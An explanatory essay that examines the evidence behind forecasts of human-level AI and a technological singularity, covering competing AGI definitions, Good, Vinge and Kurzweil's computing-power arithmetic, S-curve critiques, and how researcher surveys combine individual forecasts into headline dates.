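# The Evidence Behind Forecasts of Human-Level AI and of a Technological Singularity

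## What the two forecasts claim

The American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil expects artificial intelligence (AI) to reach human level in 2029 and a technological singularity to follow in 2045. Human-level AI matches people across some stated range of tasks. It is commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. A technological singularity is a point at which technological change becomes self-accelerating or impossible to predict. Kurzweil published both dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), after extrapolating long-run trends in computing power, and has kept them since.

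The two dates are sixteen years apart, and one can be right while the other is wrong. Machines might match people in 2029 and then improve for decades at the pace of ordinary engineering, with no singularity in 2045. Test scores and trends in computing power are relevant to the earlier date. Assessing the later date also requires evidence about how such machines would change the pace of research, and how soon.

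### Human level at what?

Three definitions of human-level AI now in use differ widely in what they require. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They excluded tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. All other tasks count, including plumbing and nursing as well as accounting. Machines that did every task better than human workers but at twice the cost would not qualify.

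The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a regular panel of AI experts, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. Its definition of AGI covers a narrower range of tasks, those in office work and other non-physical jobs. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, measured by 2025 performance, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

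Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its users, asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce "the first general AI system". A copy of the question on a prediction market, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives the resolution criteria, meaning the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened. One unified system has to do four things:

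- pass as human in a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to unmask it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people;
- average at least 90 percent on a question-and-answer test that spans many fields;
- solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems with its top answer.

One good demonstration each of the conversation and the car is enough. The technology can cost any amount and does not have to be for sale.

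Some invented systems show how easily these definitions part company.

| Hypothetical system | HLMI | The panel's AGI | "First general AI system" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software on sale that beats top professionals at all desk work, at four times their cost | No: too expensive, and no physical work | Yes | No: cannot build the car |
| One publicly announced system with robot hands that passes all four tests but loses its way in projects lasting weeks | No | No | Yes |
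| Separate machines, kept secret inside one company, that between them do every job better and more cheaply than people | Yes | No: not on sale | No: not one system, and not announced |

A date for "AGI" therefore means little until the forecaster says which of these systems would count.

### What a date refers to

Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For the individual tasks in the same survey, they defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year, whether or not the laboratory would choose to. Truck driving could therefore become feasible while every truck on the road still has a driver. The researchers also asked when full automation of labor would become feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median date was almost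 seventy years later than the one for HLMI. One possible reason is that some respondents read the question as being about adoption.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, separates three stages that forecasters often treat as one. Capability existence is when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment is when products or workflows in wide use include that ability. Societal transformation onset is when AI begins to have large, measurable effects on productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

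The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electric power came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues do not assume that AI will take as long, because companies can distribute software through the cloud almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment.

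HLMI belongs to the capability stage. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, which is a small step toward deployment, while the Metaculus system has to be announced but needs no customers. A singularity is harder to place because AI research could speed up enormously inside a laboratory while courts, hospitals and building sites carried on much as before. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying, roughly, that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. On that view, even with runaway improvement in AI, society would not visibly change right away.

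Most forecasters give a median date, the year by which they think the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. Readers can easily mistake this for the year in which the forecaster expects the event. The other 50 percent covers later dates, perhaps much later, and may include the possibility that the event never happens.

Many forecasts are also conditional on something else happening. Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so their answers leave out the delay that a major war might cause. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The panel's dates leave out the other 20 percent. If most of the panel does come to agree by then, the experts' median year for AGI is 2050, with a 25 percent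 chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

The 2050 figure is the experts' median date if the event happens this century, and it leaves out the 20 percent chance that it does not. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent, by 2065. It reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 percent. A straight line between the two published points puts that in 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years later than the conditional median. This calculation treats the panel's median answers as if one person held all of them, which is only roughly right.

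### Three meanings of "singularity"

One of the three ideas is about the abilities of machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), defines such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good did not call this a singularity, but later writers did.

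He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he labelled his conclusions as primarily opinion. He expected large computers to run at a billion pulses a second by about 1980, perhaps a million times faster than the brain. But he also counted five billion neurons in the human cortex, all working in parallel, and inferred that the machine would probably need a very large artificial neural network. He estimated that simulating all of a person's neurons might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars each. He did not expect anyone to put up that much, but he did expect close cooperation between people and computers to produce feats by 1980 that would attract large grants. These figures make the project look less fanciful, but the date is his own judgment and cannot be derived from them.

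Good had earlier guessed a different date, 1978, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined a machine with no more inborn intelligence than a lizard. A far larger budget would produce the equal of a human baby, and slightly more money would produce a baby Newton. People would teach the baby Newton how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below the level of gifted people, but thought this unlikely.

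By 1965 Good was arguing that if anyone could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This guess explains why Good gives one date where Kurzweil gives two. The two forecasts nearly coincide if getting from human level to far beyond it only takes more money, but if that step is hard, we can't infer when the intelligence explosion begins from the date of the first human-level machine.

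The second idea is that people could not foresee what would follow the singularity. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, based part of his argument on the experience of writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully and kept reaching a future they could not describe. The rest is an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speeds would be as far from people as people are from other animals, and people would be no better able to predict them than animals are to predict people.

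Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that its creation would cause prediction to break down. He based the date mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades, though he knew this might be a weak guide. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally believed, which meant the computers of the day might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, the singularity might never come. Even if the majority was right, he expected software to lag, so that self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was well beyond the brain's power.

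A singularity in Vinge's sense could in principle arrive without human-level AI, which was only one of the routes he described. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

Kurzweil's singularity is about the pace of technological change as a whole. *The Singularity Is Near* describes a future period in which change is so rapid and its effects so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. The mathematician John von Neumann described a similar idea in the 1950s. Vinge quotes a colleague of von Neumann's, who recalled a conversation with him about how ever-accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, and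 insisted that superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity.

A development in AI could fit some of these meanings but not others. Conitzer considers several outcomes if AI systems begin to build better AI systems with little human help. The process may stall after producing somewhat better AI. It may produce a much more powerful version of today's AI that easily proves theorems and breaks into computers but rarely acts outside the digital world. The resulting AI may also run factories and robots while still reasoning in terms that people understand. Or people may be unable to understand its concepts at all, just as a dog cannot consider whether to move to Japan.

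The intelligence explosion Good described would have happened in every case except the fizzle. Kurzweil's transformation of human life arguably requires the factories and robots, and Vinge's breakdown of prediction fits only the last case well. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would therefore support an intelligence explosion far more directly than either of the other two.

### From one date to the other

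Suppose that human-level AI, on one fixed definition, comes first, and that a singularity, if there is one, grows out of it. For the singularity to have happened by some year *t*, three things must all be true. Human-level AI must have arrived in a year *s* no later than *t*. Its arrival must have triggered a singularity. And the delay between the two must have been no more than *t* − *s* years. For any one arrival year, the chance of all three is the product of the three separate chances, each taken on the assumption that the ones before it hold. Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, so the arrival years exclude one another and their products simply add up:

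P(singularity by *t*) = the sum, over all years *s* up to *t*, of P(arrival in *s*) × P(trigger, given arrival in *s*) × P(delay of at most *t* − *s* years, given arrival in *s* and a trigger)

A forecast of human-level AI supplies the first factor and nothing else.

In an invented example, human-level AI is certain to come, with a 20 percent chance that it arrives in 2030, 30 percent in 2035, 30 percent in 2040 and 20 percent in 2050. Whenever it arrives, it has a 40 percent chance of triggering a singularity. If it does, the singularity follows either five or ten years later, with equal probability.

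The chance of a singularity by 2040 is the sum of the contributions from each possible arrival year. An arrival in 2030 contributes 0.20 × 0.40 × 1, or 8 percent, because either delay would have ended by 2040. An arrival in 2035 contributes 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.5, or 6 percent, because only the shorter delay would have ended by then. An arrival in 2040 contributes nothing, because neither delay would have ended. The total is 14 percent, and the same method gives the chance for other years.

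| By the end of | Human-level AI has arrived | A singularity has happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 20% | 0% |
| 2035 | 50% | 4% |
| 2040 | 80% | 14% |
| 2045 | 80% | 26% |
| 2050 | 100% | 32% |
| 2055 | 100% | 36% |
| 2060 and after | 100% | 40% |

The median date for human-level AI is 2035. The singularity has no median date because its probability never rises above 40 percent, and a median requires 50. If human-level AI arrived five years sooner, every row of the table would move five years earlier, but the singularity's maximum probability would still be 40 percent.

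A forecaster with exactly these beliefs could truthfully say "2045, if it happens". The forecaster gives the singularity a 40% chance of ever happening, a 14% chance of happening by 2040 and a 26% chance of happening by 2045, so the conditional median is 2045. Without "if it happens", the statement becomes a forecast that the forecaster thinks is probably wrong.

The singularity's median date is also very sensitive to the trigger's probability when that probability is near 50 percent. Raising it to 70 percent, with everything else unchanged, gives the singularity a median date of 2050. At 51 percent the median is 2060, and at 49 percent there is no median date. Two forecasters who agree completely about human-level AI and the length of the delay could therefore publish forecasts that seem incompatible because their estimates for the trigger differ by two percentage points.

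Some forecasters do answer the further questions separately. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely a dramatic increase in the pace of technological progress would be once HLMI existed. The median answers were 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. These figures reflect both whether HLMI would trigger the increase and how long that would take. They had not changed since 2016, although the median date for HLMI had moved thirteen years earlier in the latest survey alone.

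The median forecast on Metaculus is that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every intellectual field, will arrive about 28 months after a "weak" form of AGI. Weak AGI is an easier milestone than HLMI, so adding 28 months to a date for HLMI would mix two definitions. Calling the first superintelligence a singularity in Vinge's or Kurzweil's sense would also require a further argument about its effects.

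The sum above also assumes that human-level AI comes before the singularity, but the order may be reversed. AI research consists mostly of writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results, and a machine could do all of it without being able to rewire a house or nurse a patient. Sarma and colleagues therefore list the automation of nearly all AI research and development as a separate threshold. If crossing it set off a feedback loop, which is disputed, an intelligence explosion could begin before HLMI existed, and HLMI would then be one of its products. The same formula works for this case if the automation of AI research replaces human-level AI and the trigger and the delay are given new figures.

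That milestone needs a definition as much as AGI does. AI companies have begun to pursue it, but when Conitzer joined a working group on the subject in October 2026, its members soon found that they had to agree on what they meant. AI already helps people build the next model faster, though people still carry out some of the steps. The group could not assume that a process would count if people still had to supply the hardware, or approve each step based on the AI's own argument.

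## How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil derived both dates partly from a curve showing how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. He plotted 49 well-known twentieth-century machines by the instructions they performed per second for each thousand dollars of cost, adjusted for inflation. The points rise through five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Steady exponential growth would form a straight line on his logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the figure by the same amount. His curve bends upward because the time computing per dollar took to double fell from about three years at the start of the century to two in the middle and one by 2005. He expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, and the 2045 date in particular depends on that.

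### The brain, the price of a computer and 2029

To read a date off the curve, Kurzweil needed the brain's capacity in the same unit, calculations per second. He scaled up from small regions that researchers had simulated in software. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina detects edges and movements ten million times a second, and that a computer needs about a hundred instructions to reproduce each detection. That makes a billion instructions a second for 0.02 grams of tissue. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier, which gives 7.5 × 10¹³, or roughly 10¹⁴. Scaling up from a simulation of part of the cerebellum gave 10¹⁵. Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ to be conservative, and thought that copying a particular person's mind, neuron by neuron, might take 10¹⁹. Later forecasters have estimated the brain's capacity more carefully.

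A thousand-dollar computer in 2005 performed about 10⁹ calculations per second, one ten-millionth of the brain's rate. Matching the brain would take a little over 23 doublings, which at one a year meant 2028. Kurzweil projected that the doubling time would keep falling, which moved the date to 2025. He then moved it to about 2020 by counting on specialized chips and the idle capacity of internet-connected computers. He expected supercomputers to match the brain's rate around 2010.

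Kurzweil's date of 2029 allows extra time for software, which he thought would take about a decade longer than the thousand-dollar hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected engineers to get the software by studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling roughly every year, and researchers already had working models of a couple of dozen regions. He called it conservative to conclude that effective models of the whole brain would exist by the mid-2020s. He expected engineers to add the brain's methods to their existing tools, and a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to identify the machine.

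The forecast for 2029 therefore rests more on neuroscience than on the curve of computing power. Kurzweil wrote that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and that the software is even more critical. He gives both a rate of progress and a target for hardware, which is enough to calculate a year, but only a rate for software. Scanners may double their resolution every year, but nobody knows how many doublings it takes to understand a brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of the argument by a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out that he never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time. Other critics, including Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, have disputed that understanding of the brain grows exponentially.

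### A second threshold for 2045

For 2045, Kurzweil compared all the computing capacity that industry would build in a year with the capacity of all human brains together, instead of comparing one computer with one brain. Buyers were spending about $100 billion a year on computation in 2005, and he assumed this would reach $1 trillion by 2030, which is equivalent to a billion purchases of $1,000 each. To estimate the capacity of all human brains, he rounded the population up to ten billion and assumed 10¹⁶ calculations per second for each person.

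| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Thousand-dollar purchases in the year | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| New machine capacity built in the year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Capacity of all human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Machines built in the year, relative to all human brains | equal | a billion times greater |

The arithmetic is correct, but it requires computing capacity to grow much faster than it did in 2005. Between the two columns, the capacity that a thousand dollars buys rises a billionfold, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, in about fourteen years. That takes 30 doublings, or one every five to six months. Kurzweil thought specialized chips and borrowed capacity would probably lift the early figure to 10²⁰, which would still leave 20 doublings at about eight months each. If capacity kept doubling once a year, as it did in 2005, the rise from 10¹⁷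 to 10²⁶ would last until about 2061.

AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil counts the machines built in a year when he should count all the machines in use. If spending is constant and computing per dollar doubles every year, all the machines ever built have at most twice the computing power of those built in the latest year, so correcting the mistake moves the date by at most one year.

The choice of a billion matters much more. By Kurzweil's figures, machines built in the early 2030s will already equal all of humanity. He expects them to be more capable than a comparison of raw figures would show, because they will run constantly at full capacity, remember accurately and share skills instantly. Yet he says this "will not represent the Singularity", because it does not yet amount to a profound expansion of human intelligence, as a billionfold increase will. AI Impacts finds it unclear why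 the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough, although a billion might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something drastic should surely have happened.

In Kurzweil's fuller explanation, machines that match human intelligence are "just the precursor". They will have access to their own design and will improve it in ever faster cycles. He places the singularity at the point where technical progress becomes too fast for people without enhanced brains to follow. This is a clearer reason to expect a break in history, and it resembles Good's intelligence explosion. But Kurzweil's calculation doesn't include redesign cycles or measure what people can follow. It would give 2045 even if machines never improved their own designs, as long as computing per dollar kept to the curve. If Kurzweil had chosen a thousandfold instead of a billionfold, a straight line between his two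 points on a logarithmic scale would put the singularity in about 2036. A millionfold would put it in 2040.

Kurzweil stresses that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity hardly matter. If his estimate were a thousand times too low, the singularity would come only about eight years later, and if it were a billion times too low, about 21 years later. This tolerance for error is a strength of exponential forecasts, but it holds only while doublings are fast. At sixteen months per doubling, the same errors would delay the singularity by 13 and 40 years.

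### What he has kept and what has changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that one dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when his earlier book came out. Over eighteen years, that is one doubling every sixteen months, which matches the doubling time he now gives. Yearly doubling would have given a factor of about 262,000, and he had expected even faster growth than that. The acceleration on which he based the 2045 date did not continue.

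His newer numbers make it possible to rerun the old calculation. In an interview for Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he put the last point on his chart, for 2023, at 135 billion calculations per second for one dollar, or about 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for a thousand dollars. The right-hand column below extends that figure, doubling it every sixteen months. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would shift the results by less than a year.

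| What $1,000 buys, in calculations per second | Date expected in 2005 | Date at sixteen months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁶ (one human brain) | about 2020 | about 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ (yearly production equals all human brains) | early 2030s | about 2036 |
| 10²⁶ (yearly production is a billion times greater) | mid-2040s | about 2076 |

The first row only slightly weakens the 2029 forecast. A human-level machine could cost more than a thousand dollars, and if the brain's capacity is really 10¹⁴, Kurzweil's lowest estimate, a thousand dollars could already buy that capacity by 2023. The last row is a much bigger problem. Spending ten trillion dollars a year instead of one would bring its date forward by only four or five years. Better algorithms could achieve more with each calculation, but the 2005 argument does not include them.

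Kurzweil has nonetheless kept the 2045 date, but he has changed his description of what will happen then. In the 2024 book, he predicts that people will connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and that by 2045 this will extend their minds "many millions-fold". That multiple is much smaller than a billion and fits the slower curve better. At sixteen months per doubling, a thousand dollars would buy about 1.25 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second by 2045. A million brains' worth of computing would then cost around $800,000, or $8,000 on the lowest brain estimate. His multiple also varied in 2005, from a billion in one place to trillions in another. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of the newer book, calls his singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design" and describes him as more confident of it than ever.

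This version of the forecast also requires a working connection between brains and machines, which cheaper computing alone cannot provide. In September 2026, Kurzweil joined Subsense, a startup trying to build one. According to Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, Subsense wants to send magnetically controlled particles into the brain through the nose and is still testing parts of the method, partly on mice. Its better-known rival Neuralink has put implants into roughly a dozen people. These let paralyzed patients control computers by thought, which is still far from adding new layers to the cortex.

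His definition of human-level AI has changed too. In 1999 and 2005 the milestone for 2029 was passing the Turing test. The 2024 book keeps the test but uses demanding rules that Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor drew up for a bet. He argues that a machine able to pass would by then be far beyond the best people in most fields, and would have to hide its abilities because instantly answering any mathematical problem would reveal that it was a machine. According to an article on the legal website JD Supra, the book requires AI to match the top experts in every specialized field, which may explain why he has not moved his 2029 date earlier when others predict AGI sooner. In the *Science Friday* interview he used another definition, that "a computer can do anything a human can do", and said he had predicted this in 1999 together with the Turing test.

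An AI without a body could pass the test, or equal the leading experts in every field, and still be unable to do everything a human can. So Kurzweil's supporters and critics may well disagree in 2029 about whether he was right.

Kurzweil told *Science Friday* that the 2029 milestone would probably come early, but that he saw no reason to change the date. In September 2026, the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported that he still stood by 2029 and by his forecast of a millionfold gain in intelligence by 2045. In November 2026, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?*, he described AI as an extension of humanity that will keep expanding exponentially, and gave no date.

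### Is there a break in the curve?

An exponential curve has no special point. A quantity that doubles every year doubles between 2044 and 2045 just as it did between 2004 and 2005. The position of the "knee", where the curve seems to shoot upward, depends on the scale of the vertical axis. A curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking, like the one Kurzweil drew in 2005, can be steeper than an exponential and still be finite at every date. Some other forecasters fit curves that reach infinity at a particular date, but Kurzweil does not.

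In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly concludes that a singularity will always appear to be about to happen and will never come. On an exponential curve, one can say in any year that growth is starting to steepen, and Kurzweil's own books illustrate this. In 2005 he wrote that technological change was beginning to reach the knee of the curve, and in 2024 he wrote that the world had entered the "sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s.

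Kurzweil accepts the mathematics. He wrote in 2005 that growth rates would remain finite but become so extreme that they would seem to "rupture the fabric of human history", at least to people without enhanced minds. In 2024 he called "singularity" a metaphor for our present inability to comprehend the change, and said people will enhance their thinking quickly enough to adapt. This answers the objection, but he can no longer claim that the curve alone determines the 2045 date, which also depends on a threshold he chose.

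The historian Michael Bess goes further and argues that such growth cannot last. Kurzweil had predicted twenty years' worth of progress, at the rate of the year 2000, in fourteen years, and then another twenty years' worth in seven. In *Appendix L*, Bess objects that this reasoning soon becomes absurd if taken literally. He would be right if each period were half as long as the one before, because the periods would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil's actual rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Under that rule, the first four periods last about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. Later periods keep shrinking, but more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit. Progress in the twenty-first century would therefore be finite, though hard to believe, at about 15,000 years' worth at the rate of 2000 (Kurzweil says about 20,000).

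A more damaging possibility is that the exponential is only the first part of an S-curve, which rises steeply, slows and levels off at a ceiling. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies S-curves in technology and society, argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) that this is true of every exponential in real growth. He places the knee no later than the point where growth has reached about 13 percent of its ceiling. On the standard S-curve, the logistic, growth at that point is 13 percent below the original exponential, so the slowdown is becoming visible. From that point, growth can continue only by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.13, or less than eight. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis rounds this to one order of magnitude, far less than the billionfold growth that Kurzweil needs.

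Kurzweil had already replied to this kind of argument in 2005. He wrote that each computing technology follows an S-curve, but that another takes over when it nears its limit, as had happened at least four times. He also argued that the physical limits are remote. He estimated that a one-kilogram computer could reach 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat, which is 10¹⁶ times as fast as a $1,000 computer would have to be in 2045 for his forecast to hold.

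Developments since then have contradicted both Modis and Kurzweil. If computing had been at the knee in 2005, Modis's limit would have allowed it to become about eight to ten times cheaper, but by 2023 it had become 11,200 times cheaper. Modis could answer that the knee for computing came later, or that his argument is about technology as a whole. But if nobody can locate an S-curve's ceiling in advance, the curve does not rule out 2045. Kurzweil was right that growth would continue, but it did not keep accelerating as he predicted and as his argument for 2045 required.

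### Who chose the milestones?

As a second kind of evidence for acceleration, Kurzweil listed major events from the origin of life to the computer and plotted the time between each event and the next against how long ago it happened. On logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line. In response to the objection that he had picked events that fit, Kurzweil said he had combined fifteen lists by different authors, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend in all of them. He also used a chart of 28 "canonical milestones" that Modis had distilled from such lists.

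Combining lists corrects for one person's bias but not for a bias that all the authors share. People know far more about recent events than about remote ones, and divide the recent past more finely. A historian who names a few events from the last hundred years, a few from the last thousand and a few from the last million will produce roughly this straight line whether or not the pace of change has increased. Modis adds that his milestone dates are generally averages over clusters of events, so someone also had to decide which events belonged together.

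Modis rejects the conclusion that Kurzweil drew from his data. In *The Singularity Myth*, he complains that Kurzweil neither checks his data carefully nor estimates the uncertainties. An S-curve fitted to the same milestones puts the peak of change around 1990, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis compared the predictions of the exponential and S-curve fits after twenty years. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The S-curve predicted the next milestone around 2033, and he thought it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

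This test is fair in principle, but like the original chart, it lacks a rule for what counts as a milestone. An admirer of Kurzweil could nominate the smartphone for 2008 and some advance in machine learning for 2015 or 2018, and neither side could show that a milestone had failed to appear.

### His record as a forecaster

Kurzweil also appeals to his past successes. In 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86 percent. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports this figure but adds that some independent estimates have been much lower, and that Bill Gates once said nobody was better than Kurzweil at predicting the future of AI. Such scores depend heavily on how much credit the grader gives to predictions that came true late or in part. For example, Kurzweil predicted that a thousand-dollar computer would have the power of a human brain by around 2020. A generous grader could use the estimate of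 10¹⁴ and call the prediction a few years early, while a strict one would use the 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil actually chose and mark it wrong.

Even if the 86 percent score is fair, it does not mean that the forecasts for 2029 and 2045 each have an 86 percent chance of coming true. Many of the predictions about portable devices, wireless connections and speech recognition follow from one prediction, that computing will keep getting smaller and cheaper. Someone who got that right would be right dozens of times without having shown any skill at predicting neuroscience or medicine.

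His forecasts in those fields have been less accurate. In 2005 he expected biotechnology to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow aging in the 2010s, and nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s. In his 2024 book he expects biotechnology to cure diseases over the coming decade and nanotechnology to mature in the 2030s. He has pushed both forecasts back by about ten years but still expects the singularity, which depends on them, in 2045.

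Kurzweil's record gives some support to his forecast of human-level AI by 2029. By his account, the experts at a Stanford conference on his 1999 prediction expected it to take a hundred years on average, and none thought it would come within thirty. By May 2022 the consensus on Metaculus had moved to 2029, the date he had given. He credits new algorithms, large amounts of data and cheaper computing for the AI systems that changed people's minds. Those systems did not come from the complete model of the brain he had expected by the mid-2020s. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, he will have been right about the date and the importance of computing power, but largely wrong about where the software would come from.

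## What surveys and forecasting platforms measure

Anyone can check the steps that led Kurzweil to his dates. Surveys and forecasting platforms instead combine the dates given by many people, who may each have reasoned differently, into a single date. The longest-running series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, the group that reconstructed Kurzweil's argument. Katja Grace has led all four of its surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and kept the questions nearly identical. Other organizations collect forecasts from people with a good forecasting record or from anyone who wants to take part.

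### Who answers

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for a completed survey. Of the people they reached, 2,778 (15 percent) responded. The respondents' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. For full automation of labor, the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116.

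The survey's 15 percent response rate could bias its results if the people who answered think differently from those who did not. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people usually get a response rate of about 10 percent, and that a similar survey of AI researchers got 4 percent. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end.

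Most of this defense answers a different complaint, that people worried about AI were more willing to take part and so inflated the estimated risk of human extinction. Correcting for the bias that Grace's team could measure would probably move the HLMI date somewhat earlier than 2047. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 16 percent less likely than average to respond, and they expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else.

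The team could compare respondents with non-respondents only on traits it could look up, which don't include opinions about the future. A researcher who thinks talk of human-level AI is silly may well ignore an email about the future of AI progress. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which about 10 percent of non-respondents seemed to have declined because of their views, but doubts that the true share is that high. Even if it is, the effect on the forecast dates would be modest compared with the effects of wording described below.

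AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". The researchers responded in December 2024, so even the newest survey's answers predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

### From three numbers to one date

Each person asked about HLMI in the 2023 survey gave three numbers rather than a full probability curve. Half estimated how many years it would take for the probability that HLMI was feasible to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half estimated the probability that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

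Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This gives a smooth curve, defined by two parameters, that starts at zero and rises toward 100 percent. They averaged all 1,714 curves to get a combined probability for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50 percent.

An invented example with three respondents shows how much the last step matters.

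| Chance of HLMI by | 2033 | 2043 | 2063 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Moderate | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Skeptic | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 23% | 45% | 62% |

A straight line between the last two columns shows the mean reaching 50 percent in 2049. The moderate respondent, who is in the middle on every date, reaches 50 percent in 2043. The mean gets there later because the skeptic's probabilities are so low. If the optimist were the outlier instead, the high probabilities would make the combined date earlier.

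*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer in the 2016 survey for a 50 percent chance of full automation was 100 years, or 2116. The averaged curve for the same survey reached 50 percent later than that. In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve reached 50 percent in 2116, so comparing it with the 2016 median would wrongly suggest that forecasts had not changed, even though researchers had come to expect full automation sooner.

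The gamma curve always reaches 100 percent eventually, so it cannot represent someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that HLMI will never exist. When respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, the team entered 100 million years. Half of the respondents to the question about full automation gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so the last year they considered was 2073. Their probabilities for 2116, 43 years later, are extrapolated from the fitted curve.

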